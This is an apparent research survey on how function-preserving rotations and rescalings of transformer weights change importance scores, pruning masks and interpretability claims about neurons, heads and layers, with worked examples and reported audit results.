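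Older models often use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1). Rotating (3, 4) by a quarter turn first gives (−4, 3), which LayerNorm also turns into (−1, 1), whereas rotating after LayerNorm gives (−1, −1). Once the gains are folded into the weights that follow, LayerNorm is compatible only with rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place or reverse it. In a model with thousands of coordinates, all but one dimension can still be rotated freely.

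This restriction disappears if we change the architecture slightly. LayerNorm removes the component along the all-ones direction, so we can remove it in advance from everything the network writes to the stream. The stream then has zero mean, which makes LayerNorm without its gains and offsets the same as RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this identity to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models, after which any rotation leaves the outputs unchanged.

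| Part | Function-preserving change | Condition | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reorder them | All use the same nonlinear function | Each neuron, apart from its number |
| Relu neuron | Incoming weights × c, outgoing ÷ c | c > 0 | Products of incoming and outgoing weights |
| GELU neuron | No rescaling | | The scale of its weights |
| SwiGLU neuron | Up weights × c, down weights ÷ c | c ≠ 0, gate unchanged | The scale of the gate weights |
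| Value and output | V → BV, O → OB⁻¹ | B invertible, one per key-value group | OV |
| Query and key, no RoPE | Q → AQ, K → (Aᵀ)⁻¹K | A invertible, one per key-value group | QᵀK |
| Query and key, RoPE | The same | A only turns and scales each pair | QᵀRK at every distance |
| Heads | Reorder them | Groups stay together | Each head, apart from its number |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotate it everywhere | Gains folded into the next matrices | Angles and relative lengths |
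| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotate it everywhere | Gains folded in, all-ones direction kept | Angles and relative lengths |

### What remains of weights, coordinates, neurons and heads

Little of a single weight's role survives a rotation of the residual stream. Every large matrix in a transformer reads from the stream or writes to it, so the rotation spreads each weight across a whole row or column. If a super weight in a down matrix accounts for most of a neuron's output, a rotation can divide its effect among thousands of entries, and zeroing any one of them would then remove only a small share. The original experiment still shows that removing a certain vector from the stream wrecks the model, but the vector fits into a single entry only because of the choice of coordinates.

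A coordinate of the residual stream has no fixed identity either, but directions are equivariant, and the angles between them stay the same. Inside a head, angles can change. Yao and colleagues show that without RoPE, no fixed measure of lengths or angles between keys gives the same result for all equivalent weights. With RoPE, ordinary lengths and cosines can still differ between equivalent weights, because the factor applied to each pair of coordinates can be chosen separately. RoPE does give each pair an identity, which value coordinates lack, because each pair rotates at its own speed and so cannot be swapped with another.

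A neuron is more stable under the changes in the table. It responds to the same inputs in every resulting network, and its contribution to the residual stream is the same vector up to the common rotation. Its index can change, but the invariance test allows for that.

Attention heads survive reparameterization in the same way, and the products QᵀK and OV describe what each head does. François and Ravera recommend working with these products directly. Rotating the residual stream still changes their entries, turning QᵀK into UQᵀKUᵀ, but it also changes every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. In grouped-query attention, a head keeps its identity even though it shares its key and value matrices with other heads.

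### Why layer claims are sturdier

Every change in the table either stays inside one layer or applies a single rotation U to all layers, so none moves computation between layers. If layer 10 adds a vector m to the residual stream in the original network, it adds Um in the rotated one. Later matrices undo the rotation, so deleting the layer has the same effect on the output of both networks. A claim that the model needs layer 10 for a task therefore provably passes the invariance test for every change in the table.

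In some networks, most clearly linear ones, the layer that holds a computation can be as arbitrary as a choice of coordinates. If two layers compute W₂W₁x with nothing in between, then (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x gives the same result for any invertible g, as Zhao and colleagues describe. When W₁ is invertible, we can set g = W₁⁻¹. The first layer then becomes the identity and the second computes W₂W₁x, so a claim that the first layer holds the computation fails. Successive transformer layers have nonlinear functions and normalization between them, which prevent us from moving computation between layers this way.

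We can also renumber a transformer's layers without changing its outputs. A layer whose output matrices are zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so inserting one below layer 10 turns the old layer 10 into layer 11. This makes the network deeper, which changes its architecture. The depth could stay the same only if the model already had such a layer that we could move, and the new weights would then be equivalent in the strict sense. The computation would still happen in a single block, though the block's number would change.

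A reparameterization can also move computation between a skip connection and the MLP beside it. A relu MLP can copy its input, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, but this takes two extra neurons for each coordinate. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) find in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* that a relu MLP generally cannot absorb the skip connection without adding neurons.

Another class of changes multiplies the skip connection at each depth by a scalar. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, notes that for any positive numbers a₁, a₂, … there is a network with the same function whose stream at depth ℓ is aℓ times the original. The normalization removes the factor before any block reads the stream. Unless all the factors are equal, the skip connection has to multiply the stream by aℓ₊₁/aℓ instead of 1, which a standard transformer cannot do. The change doesn't move work between layers,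 but it can alter measurements that compare them. Mazaheri studies the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at each depth. If we double the stream from layer 20 onward, that derivative doubles for layer 10 and stays the same for layer 30, so ranking layers by its size could give a different order. Mazaheri therefore draws conclusions only from quantities measured after the model's final normalization.

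A critic who wants to challenge the claim that layer 10 does something therefore has to compare networks with different depths, widths or components, or assume an unusual set of weights. That comparison is fair if the claim is meant to hold for every possible way of computing the function, but most claims about layers assume a fixed architecture.

### Is the list complete?

Completeness matters for measurements that stay the same under every change in the table, because an unknown symmetry could still alter them.

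Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. In two-layer ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only symmetries, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that appear only at certain weights. A neuron that never switches on contributes nothing to the output, so we can change its incoming weights without any effect as long as it stays off.

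The opposite case, where every neuron in a relu layer is positive on every input that can reach it, is worse for claims about neurons. Relu then does nothing, so the layer is linear and suitable invertible matrices can mix its neurons without changing the network's output. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) builds a network where this happens even though no pair of adjacent layers has a hidden symmetry on its own. The first two layers restrict the third layer's inputs so that its neurons are always positive. Checking each pair of layers separately can therefore miss some of a network's equivalent weights. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues review suggest that hidden symmetries become rarer as layers get wider and more common as networks get deeper.

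Tran and colleagues prove that the table is complete for a single attention layer, with or without RoPE. If two such layers compute the same function, reordering one layer's heads and making the permitted changes within them produces the other layer. The proof first shows that distinct heads cannot cancel each other's outputs, which rules out most other ways of dividing the computation among heads.

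The theorem requires that each matrix has full rank and that no two heads have the same attention pattern on all inputs. The second condition matters for localization because two heads with the same QᵀK attend to the same tokens with the same weights, so they affect the layer's output only through the sum O₁V₁ + O₂V₂. We can then move part of what one head copies to the other without changing the output, so the claim that the first head does the copying loses its meaning. Two heads almost never have exactly the same attention pattern by chance, but if their patterns were nearly the same, the copying could be divided differently between them with little change to the output.

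It is harder to identify every weight change that leaves a whole transformer's outputs unchanged. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* called the question open for deep attention networks. In June, Tran and colleagues knew of no complete description across the layers of a deep model. In November, *Your Query Is My Key* credited Wang and Wang with a complete characterization for standard transformers, including those with RoPE. The proof by Tran and colleagues covers one attention layer at a time, so it cannot rule out interactions between layers like those in ReLU networks. The argument that claims about layers survive reparameterization has the same gap, because it relies on the known symmetries.

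### Rotations in working models

Engineers routinely apply these changes, especially in quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights and activations to a coarse grid. The largest value in a vector sets the spacing of the grid, so one outlier makes all the other values less precise. A rotation can spread the outlier across the vector, for example by turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the maximum.

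Bento and Seabra trace the idea to SliceGPT, which rotates the residual stream to make models smaller. QuaRot applies randomized rotations at several points in a model to remove outliers, and SpinQuant learns which rotations work best for the quantized model. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the technique to vision transformers, where the rotation includes the image-patch embeddings and the final classifier.

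GaugeQuant, Bento and Seabra's method, learns its rotations during a short period of extra training by penalizing large activations. They compared it with a control that had the same extra training but no rotation. After they rounded the weights of LLaMA-2 7B to four bits, its perplexity was 5.45 with GaugeQuant and 13.22 for the control. Without rounding, both had a perplexity of 4.08, as expected if the rotations don't change the model's function. These perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. The gain did not carry over to reasoning tasks, where average accuracy with both weights and activations rounded to four bits was 59.4% for GaugeQuant and 60.9% for the control.

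A rotation between the value and output matrices can be folded into the weights, so the converted model has the same architecture and runs at the same speed. In the MLP, a rotation of the neurons' activity cannot be moved back through SwiGLU into the earlier weights, so GaugeQuant applies it while the model runs and folds the inverse into the down matrix. The neurons still respond as before, but column 88 of the down matrix no longer corresponds to neuron 88. Using a list of neurons from the original model to edit columns of the converted one would therefore change a mixture of neurons.

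## How importance scores change when the function does not

Localization claims often start from an importance score, a number used to rank weights, neurons, heads or layers by how much each seems to matter. A researcher scores every part and selects the highest or lowest scorers, and this selection is the mask. Pruning methods delete the low scorers to make a model smaller, and some unlearning methods change only the high scorers. A ranking passes the invariance test only if it is the same for all equivalent weights. Of the six scores below, four change under rescaling and all six can change under rotation.

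### Six scores

Weight magnitude, |w|, is the simplest score and needs no data. Gradient magnitude, |g|, measures how fast the loss changes with w, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w. Weight times gradient, |w·g|, estimates how much the loss would change if we set w to zero. Researchers call it a first-order Taylor score because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate until w reaches zero.

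Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, used weight times gradient to prune two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. They added up the scores of the weights in each attention head or MLP neuron and ranked the totals within each block. They also ranked the same heads and neurons by diagonal Fisher information. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the weights change, and its diagonal has one entry per weight. They used the empirical Fisher, whose diagonal is the average of g² over a set of examples.

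Elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning a new task without losing old ones, uses the same diagonal. As *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) sets out, it adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

A weight with a high Fisher score on the old task is therefore expensive to move.

The two remaining scores concern a neuron's activity, h. Low activation variance means that the neuron does nearly the same thing on every input, so a constant could replace it. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, multiplies the variance by the squared norm of the neuron's outgoing weights. If we replace h by its mean, the input to the next layer changes by (mean − h) times the outgoing weights. The average squared length of that change is

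Var(h) · ‖outgoing weights‖².

### A rescaled neuron overtakes its neighbour

An example network sums two relu neurons, each of the form a · relu(b · x). The first has (a, b) = (2, 1) and the second has (1, 1). For the input 1, the network outputs 2 + 1 = 3. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5.

The error is 1, so the derivative with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a. The gradient is (1, 2) for the first neuron and (1, 1) for the second. Their squared norms are 5 and 2, so the first neuron matters more by this score.

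We rewrite the second neuron as (1/4, 4), which leaves its output unchanged for every input. Its gradient becomes (4, 1/4), with a squared norm of about 16.06, so the neuron now ranks first by a wide margin. The table gives the other scores for the same two neurons, where v is the variance of relu(x) over some set of inputs.

| Score | First neuron (2, 1) | Second neuron (1, 1) | Second neuron as (1/4, 4) |
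|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 5 | 2 | 16.06 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 5 | 2 | 16.06 |
| Sum of weight × gradient | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation variance | v | v | 16v |
| Variance × squared outgoing weight | 4v | v | v |
| Drop in output when removed | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a single example, the empirical Fisher score is the squared gradient, so its ranking also reverses. Weight times gradient does not change, and neither does the effect of removing the neuron.

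Still, weight times gradient poorly predicts how removing a neuron changes the loss in this example. Removing the first neuron lowers the output to 1, which is as far below the target as 3 was above it, so the loss stays at 0.5. Removing the second neuron lowers the output to 2 and the loss to zero. The score ranks the first neuron higher because it extrapolates from the slope of the loss at the starting point, but the loss starts rising again before that neuron is fully removed.

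### The general rules

As in the sharp-minima counterexample, multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c, so their product stays the same and the squared gradient is divided by c². Multiplying all of a relu neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c multiplies its activity by c and the variance of that activity by c², and divides the squared norm of the outgoing weights by c². In the table, c is the factor applied to the weight or activity being scored, and the last two columns describe coordinates that a rotation mixes with one another.

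| Score | Rescaling by c | Single coordinates after rotation | Total that rotation preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Multiplied by c | Change | Sum of squares |
| Gradient magnitude | Divided by c | Change | Sum of squares |
| Weight × gradient | Same | Change | Sum with signs kept |
| Diagonal Fisher | Divided by c² | Change | Sum |
| Activation variance | Multiplied by c² | Change | Sum |
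| Variance × squared outgoing norm | Same | Change | None in general |

Salim and colleagues describe the Fisher score as independent of a weight's magnitude. The weight does not appear in the formula, but doubling it and halving its partner still divides its score by four.

Whether this is a problem depends on how one uses the diagonal Fisher. Elastic weight consolidation multiplies the score by the squared distance the weight has moved. If rescaling makes a weight c times as large, it also makes any corresponding change to that weight c times as large, so the c² in the squared distance cancels the 1/c² in the score. Two equivalent networks therefore receive the same penalty for the same change in function. Ranking weights by Fisher score alone leaves the 1/c² in place, so rescaling can change the ranking.

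Rescaling can also make one layer's weights larger and another's smaller. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines measures of how well a layer is trained that are computed from weight matrices alone. In a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling can make several of these measures, including the matrix norms, arbitrarily large or small. Ranking layers by the norm of their weights therefore fails the invariance test, while claims that a model needs a certain layer pass it if they rest on ablation.

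One measure in that group, alpha, does not change under rescaling. It describes how the eigenvalues of WᵀW are distributed, and a common way of estimating it uses only their ratios. But alpha was a poor sign of good training in 100 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Resetting a middle layer to its initial weights often left accuracy high but moved alpha far outside the 2 to 6 range that is supposed to mark a well-trained layer. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* treats these resets as function-preserving, but they preserve the outputs only approximately, so they are weaker evidence than an exact rescaling.

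Guarantees about pruning and rounding often bound the change in output by the distance between the old weights and the new ones, so they also depend on the size of the weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, point out that rescaling one of two ReLU networks can make this distance arbitrarily large without changing either function. The bound can therefore exceed the actual change in output by any amount.

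### Ranking neurons by variance

Asiaee's result for activation variance is as strong as possible. Each ReLU neuron has its own scaling factor, so for any order of the neurons with nonzero variance, some choice of factors ranks them all in that order.

Asiaee took two trained image classifiers and rescaled each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. The networks' outputs changed by less than 0.00001. Each method then chose half of the units to keep, once in the original network and once in the rescaled one. Asiaee compared the two choices by their Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

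In a small convolutional network with 256 such units, the overlap was 0.346 for variance and 0.359 for weight magnitude, compared with about 0.333 for two random halves. With factors this extreme, both scores mostly rank units by their random factors. Narrowing the range of factors to 0.1 to 10 raised the overlaps only to 0.371 and 0.378. Ranking by variance times squared outgoing norm selected the same units every time.

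The invariant score had much less of an advantage on networks that had not been rescaled. Asiaee pruned the same convolutional network to half of its units, then swapped internal activity between inputs to test whether the pruned and full networks still predicted the same class. They agreed in 67.5% of cases when pruned by the invariant score and 66.6% when pruned by plain variance, which is not a significant difference. In a vision transformer, all the methods ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy after pruning one MLP and retraining, and removing neurons at random gave the best single result.

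### Rotation splits a product differently

Rotation can change a score that rescaling leaves unchanged. Suppose a network uses two matrices only through their product BA, as an attention head does with its value and output matrices. The product is a sum of parts, each of which is one column of B times the matching row of A. Rescaling multiplies a column by c and divides its row by c, so the size of each part stays the same.

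Let B be the identity and A be diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The parts are

[[3, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]],

with norms 3 and 1. The first part looks three times as important as the second. If we now rotate the inner basis by 45 degrees, the parts become

[[1.5, 0.5], [1.5, 0.5]] and [[1.5, −0.5], [−1.5, 0.5]].

The two parts still add up to diag(3, 1), but each now has norm √5, or about 2.24. Neither is more important than the other, and deleting either one changes the product more than deleting the smaller part did before.

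Value and output matrices allow any invertible change of basis, which can distort the picture further. One such change splits diag(3, 1) into

[[3, −10], [0, 0]] and [[0, 10], [0, 1]],

whose norms are about 10.4 and 10.0. Most of each part exists only to cancel the other. Kim proves that one part's norm can take any value from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upwards. In this example that minimum is 1.

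This also affects LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. Some methods rank the parts of that product to decide which to keep. The product has a definite effect on the model, but "part 5 of the adapter" is defined only once someone chooses a basis.

Scores based on variance and Fisher information have the same weakness. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 5. Karasan notes that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay fixed while its diagonal changes. A suitable rotation can bring the largest coordinate variance down to the average or raise it to the top eigenvalue. If 9 and 1 are Fisher scores instead, the penalty for moving one unit along the first coordinate is 9 in the original basis. After the rotation, a penalty that uses only the diagonal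 is 5 for the same movement. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation therefore changes under rotation, though not under rescaling. The full Fisher matrix would give 9 in both bases.

Rotating the residual stream affects a whole MLP neuron less than it affects a single coordinate. The neuron's activity stays the same, as do the norms of its incoming weights and their gradient. But the total that Salim and colleagues compute can change, because it adds up the absolute value of each weight times its gradient. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and gradient (0, 1) has a total of zero, because both products are zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the products are −0.5 and 0.5, so the total is 1. Adding the products with their signs would avoid the problem, because that sum is still zero.

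Some pruning methods rely on this freedom. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) rotates the residual stream and the space between the value and output matrices to concentrate importance in fewer weights, then prunes the rotated matrices. The rotation alone does not change the model's output. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) applies the idea to hidden layers, which requires a nonlinear function compatible with rotation. This is sensible for compression, where the goal is to have many dispensable weights, but it also means that the number of weights a model needs depends on the choice of basis.

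### Any ranking is possible

Kim proves that weights computing the same function can produce any ranking of a model's parts by raw gradient norm. The theorem applies when each part contains a pair of matrices with its own rescaling factor, such as the query and key matrices of an ordinary attention head, and both matrices in every pair have nonzero gradients.

The proof starts with a single part. Let p and q be the squared gradient norms of its two matrices. If we multiply the first matrix by c and divide the second by c, the part's squared score becomes

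S² = p/c² + q·c².

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, with a value of 2√(pq), and it grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. Because it varies continuously with c, it takes every value from 2√(pq) upwards. In the two-neuron example, the squared score can be anything from 4 upwards for the first neuron and anything from 2 upwards for the second.

Let T be larger than every part's minimum score. We can give the parts, in any order, the target scores T + 1, T + 2, T + 3 and so on. Each target exceeds its part's minimum, so some factor c for that part produces it. The factors are independent and none of them changes the function, which completes the proof. Any three heads can therefore be the top three.

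The theorem also applies to SwiGLU neurons, through their up and down weights, and to LoRA parts. In grouped-query attention it applies to whole groups of heads.

Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads without changing any prediction.

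### Kim's audit of attention heads

Kim measured how far ordinary rescalings move a ranking, which a theorem about what is possible does not establish. He ran 66 audits on seven text classifiers built from DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection that includes judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases.

Each audit covered one layer and either its query and key matrices or its value and output matrices. Kim rescaled the 12 heads by different factors, from 0.125 to 10. The rescaled model made the same predictions as the original in all 66 audits, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015. Kim then ranked the heads by gradient norm on 128 examples, once with the original weights and once with the rescaled ones, and counted how many heads were in the top three both times.

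The median overlap was 1/3, so two of the three heads changed in a typical audit. Two random picks of three heads from twelve have the same median overlap. But the rankings did keep some information. In a larger set of 324 DistilBERT audits, factors from the same range gave a mean overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.25 for random picks.

Rescaling also changed other decisions based on gradients. Training methods that protect privacy shrink each example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold. Rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of examples across that threshold. It also made the change in the matrix products implied by one plain gradient step 10 to 23 times larger, so the same learning rate meant a much larger step.

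Removing the top three heads from a single layer gave accuracies that differed by up to 10.05 percentage points, depending on which of the equivalent sets of weights was used to rank the heads. Removing the bottom three gave a difference of at most 1.47 points. Kim then rescaled every layer at once, ranked all the heads in the model together, and removed either the top or the bottom 15%. Across these 14 audits, the difference reached 27.18 points for the top heads and 43.92 points for the bottom heads.

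The largest gap came from ELECTRA on the sentiment task, where the intact model was right 95.18% of the time. The two rankings agreed on 18 of the 22 heads to remove. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to guessing between two classes, with the mask from the original weights, but was 94.84% with the mask from the rescaled weights. The mask from the original weights removed every head in the final layer, while the other left two of them in place. Gradient norm was therefore a bad guide to which heads could be removed from this model even before rescaling, and an arbitrary rescaling happened to correct the harmful choice.

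The audits of other models gave similar results:

- In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the median overlap of the top three heads was again 1/3. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, it was 1/2.
- In the worst single-layer case for GPT-2-medium, removing three heads raised perplexity from 46.75 to 46.92 with one mask and to 50.09 with the other.
- Among the 5,632 SwiGLU neurons in each TinyLlama layer that Kim tested, the two lists of the top 128 had a median overlap of 35%. That is far more than the 2% expected by chance.
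- In six trained LoRA adapters, the top 12 parts overlapped by a median of 42% on one task and 33% on another. Pruning a quarter of the parts by either ranking made little difference to accuracy, with median gaps of 0.34 and 0.00 points.

One audit of GPT-2-large changed 0.05% of next-token predictions through rounding error. None of the other audits changed any.

### Mild rescalings

Factors ranging from 0.125 to 10 are extreme, so Kim repeated many of the tests with factors between 0.5 and 2. In DistilBERT, the mean overlap of the top three heads rose from 0.51 to 0.79. In the other classifiers, it was between 0.56 and 0.74. Rankings gradually become less stable as the range of factors widens, and mild rescaling preserves most of the order.

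The masks for whole models still changed. The table shows the results of removing 15% of all heads after mildly rescaling the value and output matrices. Overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the two masks, and the gap is the difference in accuracy (in percentage points) or perplexity between the two pruned models.

| Model and task | Lowest 15%: overlap | Gap | Highest 15%: overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
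| RoBERTa, sentiment | 0.833 | 0.46 points | 0.375 | 0.57 points |
| RoBERTa, question answering (QNLI) | 0.760 | 0.40 points | 0.419 | 18.47 points |
| RoBERTa, paraphrase | 0.630 | 17.89 points | 0.333 | 7.35 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.24 points | 0.517 | 4.35 points |
| GPT-2-medium, text prediction | 0.634 | 0.84 perplexity | 0.487 | 8.68 perplexity |
| GPT-2-large, text prediction | 0.565 | 0.04 perplexity | 0.367 | 18.27 perplexity |

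The accuracy gap between the pruned models is a poor measure of how much their masks differ. On the sentiment task, the two masks of top heads shared just over a third of their heads, yet the pruned models were almost equally accurate. On the paraphrase task, stronger rescaling made the masks differ more but shrank the accuracy gap from 7.35 points with mild factors to 1.47 with the most extreme ones. Removing different sets of heads can reduce accuracy by the same amount, whether small or large. A researcher who checked only the accuracy of the pruned model could miss that the claim about which heads matter had changed.

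### Results for the remedies

Kim tested three alternatives to the raw gradient norm. The first removes each head in turn and measures how much the outputs change. The second multiplies the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient, so that the rescaling factors cancel. The third, balancing, rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradient. In all 66 audits, the top three heads under each method were the same before and after rescaling. In the 14 audits of whole models, balancing produced identical masks and no accuracy gap.

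Dividing each squared gradient by the weight's Fisher score also worked in the one layer where Kim tried it. The top three heads matched, and the rank correlation between the two full rankings was 0.965. The correlation was below 1 because the method adds a small constant to the Fisher score to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant does not rescale with the weights.

Kim also pruned RoBERTa on the paraphrase task in four rounds, each time removing the seven lowest-ranked heads and recomputing the scores. The final accuracy was 89.22% with the original weights and 89.95% with the rescaled weights. Balancing removed this disagreement, giving 88.24% from both starting points, but the model was slightly worse than with either raw ranking. Balancing also doesn't determine a unique basis for a LoRA adapter, since rotating its two balanced matrices can give different matrices that are also balanced.

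### Who chose the rescaling

In all of these audits, Kim rescaled a finished model. Kim calls the extreme factors "deliberately adversarial stress tests". Even the mild range is several times wider than the imbalance left by training, since the public classifiers and vision model that Kim measured need factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. Kim nevertheless says that a ranking which changes under mild factors would change under the variation already present in ordinary models. The audits do not establish this, because none of them used factors as small as the measured ones.

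Two of Kim's results suggest that the natural imbalance has a real but small effect in models that nobody has rescaled. In the four-round pruning test, balancing the original weights lowered the final accuracy from 89.22% to 88.24%, a difference of four examples out of 408, so it apparently changed which heads the method removed. In a single step of AdamW, a standard training algorithm, balancing the weights of one RoBERTa layer barely changed the direction in which the step moved the matrix products. The new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, compared with 0.676 when the extreme factors were imposed.

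However, models do get rescaled in practice. Besides the rotations described earlier, Kim points to quantization tools that shift scale from one matrix to its partner before rounding. If someone then ranks heads by gradient norm, the ranking depends partly on scaling choices made to save memory.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* mainly tests the raw gradient norm, so it covers fewer published claims than its title might suggest. Several well-known pruning methods use weight times gradient, or the derivative of the loss with respect to a switch on each head, and rescaling changes neither of these. The reported overlaps compare each score with itself across equivalent weights, so they don't show whether gradient norms from a trained model identify the heads whose removal does the most harm. Testing that would require comparing the gradient ranking with an ablation ranking on the same model.

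## Measures that do not depend on the coordinates

A researcher can make a score invariant by measuring the function directly, by putting the weights into a standard form before scoring them, by combining quantities whose changes cancel, or by scoring something that all equivalent weights share. Each approach works for a certain class of function-preserving changes. Researchers have used the same ideas to correct measures of flatness.

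### Removing a part and measuring the output

An ablation score compares the network with and without a part. It is invariant if removing the part from two equivalent networks leaves two equivalent networks. Setting the part's activity to zero usually meets this condition because a linear change of coordinates maps zero to zero. If rescaling multiplies a neuron's activity by c, or an invertible matrix mixes a head's value coordinates, setting all of that activity to zero removes the same contribution as it did before the change.

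The effect of zeroing an attention head can depend on the parameterization if the head's values have a bias and the attention layer has an output bias. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value shifts the head's output by the same amount at every position, and the output bias can absorb the shift. Suppose a head's output varies between 2 and 4 with a mean of 3, and the output bias is 0. If we add 2 to the head's output and subtract 2 from the bias, the sum does not change. But zeroing the head leaves 0 in the original network and −2 in the shifted one. Replacing the head's output with its mean gives 3 in the original network and 5 − 2 = 3 in the shifted one, so mean ablation is invariant under this change. Models without these biases do not have this problem.

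The ablated part must also remain the same part when the coordinates change. Zeroing a whole head passes the invariance test, but zeroing the head's fifth value coordinate does not, because a rotation turns that coordinate into a mixture of others. Ablation is also slow because it needs a separate run for every part, whereas one gradient computation can score all the parts.

### Putting the weights into a standard form

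If the network uses two matrices only through their product BA, balancing multiplies B by

c = √(‖A‖ / ‖B‖)

and divides A by c. Both norms then equal √(‖A‖·‖B‖), which rescaling cannot change. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the equivalent neurons (1, 1) and (1/4, 4) both become (1, 1), so any score computed afterwards is the same for both.

One factor per pair of matrices is not enough to remove rotations. The singular value decomposition can remove them. It writes the product BA as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. Setting B = U√Σ and A = √ΣVᵀ then gives a standard form. For example, every factorization of diag(3, 1) reduces to the same two parts, with norms 3 and 1. If two singular values are equal, the choice of parts remains arbitrary. Singular values also measure just the size of each part, and a large part may respond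 only to inputs that never occur.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a standard basis for a layer's activity that takes data into account. They call it the Interaction Basis and build it in three steps:

1. Average the products of every two coordinates of the activity over a dataset, and change the basis so that the resulting matrix becomes the identity. Drop any direction in which the layer is never active.
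2. Average the products of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the new coordinates, and rotate the basis until this second matrix is diagonal. The rotation leaves the first matrix equal to the identity.
3. Rescale each direction according to its entry in the second matrix, and drop the directions with an entry of zero, since they have no effect on the outputs.

If an invertible matrix changes the layer's basis and the next layer's weights undo the change, the two versions can differ only by a rotation after step 1, and step 2 removes that difference. In the previous section, a 45-degree rotation gave two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1 the same variance of 5. If each original coordinate has mean zero and feeds directly into its own output, the procedure recovers the two original directions, with entries of 9 and 1 in the second matrix. Only the signs of the directions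 remain arbitrary, unless two entries are equal.

The basis depends on the dataset, and its derivation assumes that activity and derivatives can be averaged separately and that layers can be treated independently. A variant tested in a follow-up study produced sparse, interpretable parts in toy models but was much less useful for large language models.

### Combining quantities that change in opposite ways

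Because rescaling changes a weight and its gradient in opposite ways, a product of the two can cancel the factor. The normalized score in Kim's audit does this for whole matrices. For each part, it computes

√(Σ ‖W‖² · ‖∇W‖²),

where the sum runs over the part's matrices and ∇W is the gradient for W. The equivalent neurons (1, 1) and (1/4, 4) both score √2.

Rotating the basis inside a head preserves these norms, but stretching its coordinates by different factors does not. For example, if a matrix has weights (1, 1) and gradient (1, 3), the product of the squared norms is 2 × 10 = 20. If we double the first weight, the gradient becomes (1/2, 3) and the product becomes 5 × 9.25 = 46.25. RoPE allows such stretches if the two weights belong to different coordinate pairs, so two equivalent heads can have different scores.

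Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives 1 + 3 = 4 both before and after the stretch. Kristiadi and colleagues give the general rule for renamed coordinates, and the same algebra applies to the stretch. If a small movement v of the weights becomes Jv, then the gradient ω becomes (Jᵀ)⁻¹ω, and ωᵀv keeps its value for every invertible J. This product is the first-order change in the loss that the movement causes. When v is the weights of a whole part, ωᵀv is the signed version of weight times gradient. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero and so is the sum, so a researcher has to compute it separately for each example.

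### Distance to zero

Fisher information can also cancel the scale of a weight. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, score weight k by

√Fₖₖ · |wₖ|,

where Fₖₖ is its diagonal Fisher entry. Rescaling divides the square root by c and multiplies the weight by c.

The score comes from the Fisher distance, which measures the length of a path through weight space by how much the output distribution changes along it. A weight's importance is the distance from the trained network to the nearest network in which that weight is zero. The computable approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, moves only the weight in question, and treats the Fisher entry as constant along the path.

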